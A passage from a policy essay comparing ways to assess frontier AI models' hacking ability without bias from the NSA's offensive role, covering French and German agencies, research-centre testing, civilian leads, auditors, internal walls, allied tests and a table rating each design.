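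The BSI has less access to intelligence because it is separate from the intelligence services. In her statement, Plattner asks the services for "nil reports", which would tell the BSI when they have nothing to report. At present, the BSI presumably can't always tell whether a silent service has seen no attacks or has chosen not to report those it has seen.

### France's ANSSI and INESIA

France separated its attackers from its defenders more fully. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, founded in 2009, belongs to the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. The foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, and the military's cyber command belong to the armed forces ministry. A dispute over a flaw therefore has to be settled between departments, and nobody who runs the hackers can decide it alone. A 2018 government review presented this separation as a French principle, in contrast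 to the American and British model.

France's separate agencies share information at a coordination centre, where ANSSI meets the intelligence services and the cyber command. ANSSI can learn what attackers are doing, but the French agencies that carry out attacks may also learn what ANSSI is about to fix. Since 2023, French law has required software publishers to report significant flaws in their products to ANSSI. The rule resembles the Chinese one, except that ANSSI has no offensive mission. The rule's value as a safeguard depends on what ANSSI passes on at the centre.

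France set up its AI evaluation institute, INESIA, in January 2025 by linking four existing bodies: ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of government data scientists. The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it. INESIA evaluates models and studies their risks, but has no power to stop a release. A French assessment of a model's hacking ability would thus come from experts on attacks, measurement and AI, none of whom work for the DGSE.

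INESIA's main disadvantage is its limited access to models. France has one leading developer, Mistral, but the strongest models are American, and INESIA needs their developers' consent to test them before release. If the unpublished American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, that consent may not be enough. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators legal authority that American testers lack, as The Next Web pointed out, but a regulator who can act only once a product is on sale learns of a dangerous model too late to delay its release. INESIA also lacks first-hand experience of state hacking, so its testers would probably have to ask French intelligence how much a model would help a skilled intelligence service.

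### Research centres as outside assessors

The United States could move the tests out of the NSA without creating a new agency. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a plan by Mingyan (Iris) Liu to give the tests to federally funded research and development centres. These centres, usually run by universities or non-profits, work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so an AI company cannot gain influence by becoming a large client.

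The full text, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), describes a procedure with five steps:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA write the classified benchmark, as the June order requires.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns the test to a research centre, and the developer gives the centre access directly.
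3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs and copies of the code.
4. It sends its sponsor a classified report with its methods, results and their limits. For each standard, the report says that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or that the result is undetermined.
5. The NSA's director reads the report and decides whether the model is a covered frontier model.

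The director could still overrule the testers, but there would be a record that the NSA had not written. If a centre found that a model exceeded the threshold and the director cleared it anyway, an investigator could later ask why.

Liu took the design from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and a government official decides whether to accept the risk. Liu's plan is somewhat weaker than FedRAMP, whose security requirements are public, so anyone can argue that they are the wrong ones. Under the plan, the NSA would still help to write a secret test, and the centre could check only whether a model had passed it. If the NSA left router flaws out of the benchmark, even an honest centre would report a reassuring score.

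The plan also covers the "trusted partners" who get a model before the public does. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, invite comments and publish criteria. A partner would need a specific job in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to keep the model from leaking, and logs that others can inspect. Its commercial advantage should be in proportion to the public benefit, and doing business with the developer could not be the reason for choosing it. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership CISA ran from 2021, had no such criteria. Its first members were mostly large cloud, telecoms and security companies, and CISA's own advisers later asked it to clarify how others could join. If the criteria were published, a router maker left off the list could at least cite them to contest the decision.

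Liu estimates that the testing would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations. That is about $0.7–3.3 million per evaluation once the system is running. It would take 38 to 58 staff years, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Defense Department to buy from such centres each year.

### A civilian lead for tests and warnings

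Liu decided against CAISI, the civilian testing body, partly because it has too little money and too few staff to test models within 30 days. But even the low estimate for running the research centres is twice CAISI's $10 million annual budget, and Congress could give that money to CAISI instead. Liu's other reason, that the order keeps authority with national security agencies and CAISI isn't one, is harder to answer.

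Under a civilian lead, CAISI would receive the model, choose the tasks, run the tests and publish the result. The NSA would contribute tasks and criticism, much as it did under the 2024 arrangement, and a civilian official would sign the final assessment. Hickok argues that the June order should have set a robust public evaluation standard, and points out that CAISI was already testing unreleased models and working with American allies.

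Soghoian makes a similar proposal for public warnings, under which NIST rather than the NSA would speak for the government about broken encryption, and cryptographers would be briefed and allowed to discuss what they learned. NIST, which writes the civilian standards, would then have had to decide in December 2026 how much to tell hospitals and banks. It might still have withheld the names of the affected methods, but it would have had no codebreaking of its own to protect.

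CAISI has become less independent just when critics want to rely on it. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. An Associated Press article on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reports that its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director left within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought the arrangement might bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings.

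Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of CAISI's senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. In May, Cairncross's office had proposed a testing centre run by intelligence agencies. A civilian tester supervised by that office would employ no hackers, but people who favour the agencies that employ them could put pressure on it.

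An older proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, might protect it better. The Commerce Department would sponsor a new research centre to support CAISI. The centre could hire more flexibly than a government office, and its money would come from a department with no offensive mission.

### Auditors, walls and a duty to report

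If the NSA keeps the power to decide, others can still check its decisions. An unclassified report to Congress, which Hickok found missing from the June order, could include how many models the NSA tested, how many crossed the threshold, how often the director overruled the testers, and how many software flaws the tests found. Publishing these numbers would not reveal any test tasks.

An auditor with clearance could then read the logs and repeat some tests. Suppose the NSA judged 20 models in a year and two of the verdicts were biased. An auditor who checked five at random would have a 45% chance of picking at least one biased verdict. But the auditor could check all 20, which would hardly be possible with thousands of software flaws. Auditors would need technical staff as well as clearances, since a biased choice of tasks might look reasonable to someone without technical training.

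An agency could separate its testers from its hackers internally. The testers would have their own managers, computers and budget. They could ask the hackers which attacks matter, but could not give them an unreleased model or the flaws it found, and no operations manager would influence the testers' promotions. The NSA has a possible home for such a team. Its web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, places the centre for AI security inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, on the defensive side, although the agency's reorganisation may change that.

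In 2003 ten Wall Street firms agreed to a similar separation, between their stock analysts and their investment bankers, after investigators found emails in which analysts mocked shares they were recommending to the public. The investigators found the bias because they could demand the emails. If the NSA separated its assessors from its attackers, someone would need the same power to demand internal emails.

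A duty to pass on flaws would require testers to tell a software maker by a fixed deadline if a model under test finds a hole in the maker's real software. Only a recorded decision in the government's equities process could delay the report. Under a narrower German rule, the BSI may scan certain systems for known flaws, but it must notify the owners without delay and may not use the findings for anything else. When Plattner asked to scan more systems, she promised that the BSI would not become a "hacker agency", and she could point to this legal restriction instead of asking for trust. The NSA could also adopt her idea of nil reports by stating after every test how many flaws it found, even if it found none. An auditor could compare that number with the logs.

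### Allied tests and auditors hired by the companies

Several governments could also test the same model. In 2024 the American and British AI institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model, including its hacking ability, before its release. If three countries each tested a model with their own tasks and only one found it harmless, people would ask that country to explain its result.

The choice of countries matters because Australia's and Canada's signals intelligence agencies both attack and defend, as the NSA and GCHQ do, and all four share intelligence, so a verdict that suited one might suit them all. Germany and France would add defensive agencies and some healthy suspicion of the NSA, since German media reported in 2013 that it had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. But that distrust would also make the NSA reluctant to show them a classified benchmark, so they would have to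 design their own. Each additional government would also get early access to a model that can find flaws, and its intelligence service might want to use it.

In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now promised to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have independent board committees review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

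An auditor from outside government has no interest in carrying out attacks, but the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Ross Anderson criticised the same arrangement in the certification of security products in 2001. The audits also seem to concern how companies control their models, not whether the NSA has judged those models fairly. They would help check the NSA's judgments only if auditors ran their own hacking tests and published the scores.

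### The designs against the six routes of bias

The table gives rough judgements of how much each design would limit the six routes by which an interest in attack could bias a verdict, assuming people followed the rules.

| Design | Understating a risk | Overstating a risk | Choosing convenient tests | Withholding findings | Using early access to gather flaws | Leniency towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
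| Separate defensive agency decides | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong | Some |
| Civilian lead, with NSA advice | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong | Some | Some |
| Research centres run the NSA's tests | Some | Some | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| NIST criteria for trusted partners | Little | Some | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Reports to Congress and cleared auditors | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
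| Wall inside the agency | Some | Some | Some | Little | Some | Some |
| Duty to pass on flaws | Little | Little | Little | Some | Strong | Little |
| Tests by several allies | Some | Some | Some | Some | Could worsen it | Some |
| Auditors hired by the companies | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little |

Research centres separate assessor from attacker less well than their independence suggests, because the NSA would still help to write the test and a centre must disclose its activities fully to its sponsor. If the sponsor is the Defense Department or the NSA, any flaw the centre finds goes straight back to the side that carries out attacks. A duty to pass on flaws would fix most of this problem and has few drawbacks. But it would have almost no effect on the verdict, so it is a supplement to the other designs.

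No design offers more than "some" protection against leniency towards suppliers. A civilian department may want to promote the same companies that the NSA buys from, and allied governments often buy from them too.

### Money, expertise and walls nobody can see

Liu argues that research centres have no stake in the verdict because AI companies do not fund them. This addresses the developers' influence but hardly the attackers', since all four centres Liu names have sponsors among the agencies carrying out the order. One of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, does codebreaking research for the NSA. Its mathematicians might be superb at testing a model's grasp of encryption, but they would be judging it for their main customer. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated", but considers them a significant improvement on letting one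 agency both set and apply the standard. That is fair if the Defense Department chooses a centre that depends less on these agencies.

Another of the four, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, shows how research can end up serving attackers. In 2014 its researchers used Defense Department money to study a way to identify users of Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. A federal judge wrote in 2016 that the FBI had obtained the results by subpoena. The researchers gave the Tor Project only hints about the flaw before the project found and fixed it. A ban on passing test results to operators would therefore have to cover requests from other agencies.

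Civilian testers have no reason to favour attackers, but they may need attackers to explain what a dangerous attack looks like, much as NIST relied on the NSA over Dual_EC. A civilian office can reduce this dependence by hiring former NSA staff, as Britain's AI Security Institute hired a former GCHQ official, or by asking several sources for test tasks and publishing where each came from. CAISI's budget is too small for either method to work quickly.

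An internal wall between an agency's testers and its hackers is the cheapest design and the hardest for outsiders to trust. If the NSA announced that its testers no longer spoke to its hackers, outsiders would see no change. Even if the wall were perfect, the same director would supervise both groups and sign the assessment. A wall is much more useful when combined with an auditor who has a security clearance and can check who opened which file.

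### The NSA side's reply

People who want the NSA to keep the job have practical objections to nearly all of these proposals. The first is that every outside assessor adds a handover, and the government has at most 30 days of early access. Liu accepts that coordination would take longer. But with 15 to 30 evaluations a year, each lasting 30 days, only one to three would be under way at a time on average. A prepared centre could probably manage that unless several companies released models in the same week, which does happen.

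The need for secrecy is a better objection. A benchmark based on intelligence about foreign hackers is more likely to leak with every organisation that holds a copy, and a leaked task might reveal how the NSA watches an adversary. That risk is a strong reason not to share the benchmark with several allies, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from research centres or auditors who already handle classified work. It is no reason to conceal how many models the NSA has tested.

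The agency also claims talent that others lack, and on its AI security page it promises to bring "a hacker mindset to defense". Splitting a small group of experts between two offices could leave both too weak. General Rudd spoke of "unity of effort" across his roles in his answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and separating the assessor from the attacker would deliberately give up some of that unity.

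The shortage of technical staff is real, but it does not entirely favour the NSA. At a conference in August 2026, a speaker complained that defence intelligence struggles to keep young technical staff, who see contractors doing "the exact same work" in a more appealing job (SIGNAL Media, 2026). Research centres, whose employees are not civil servants, might hire these people more easily than the NSA can.

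Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told the same conference that people will always "double-, triple-check" what AI models produce to make sure the agency complies with the law, according to Defense One. That rule is sensible for surveillance, but it would not catch a biased verdict, because choosing a convenient test or keeping a flaw secret can be legal.
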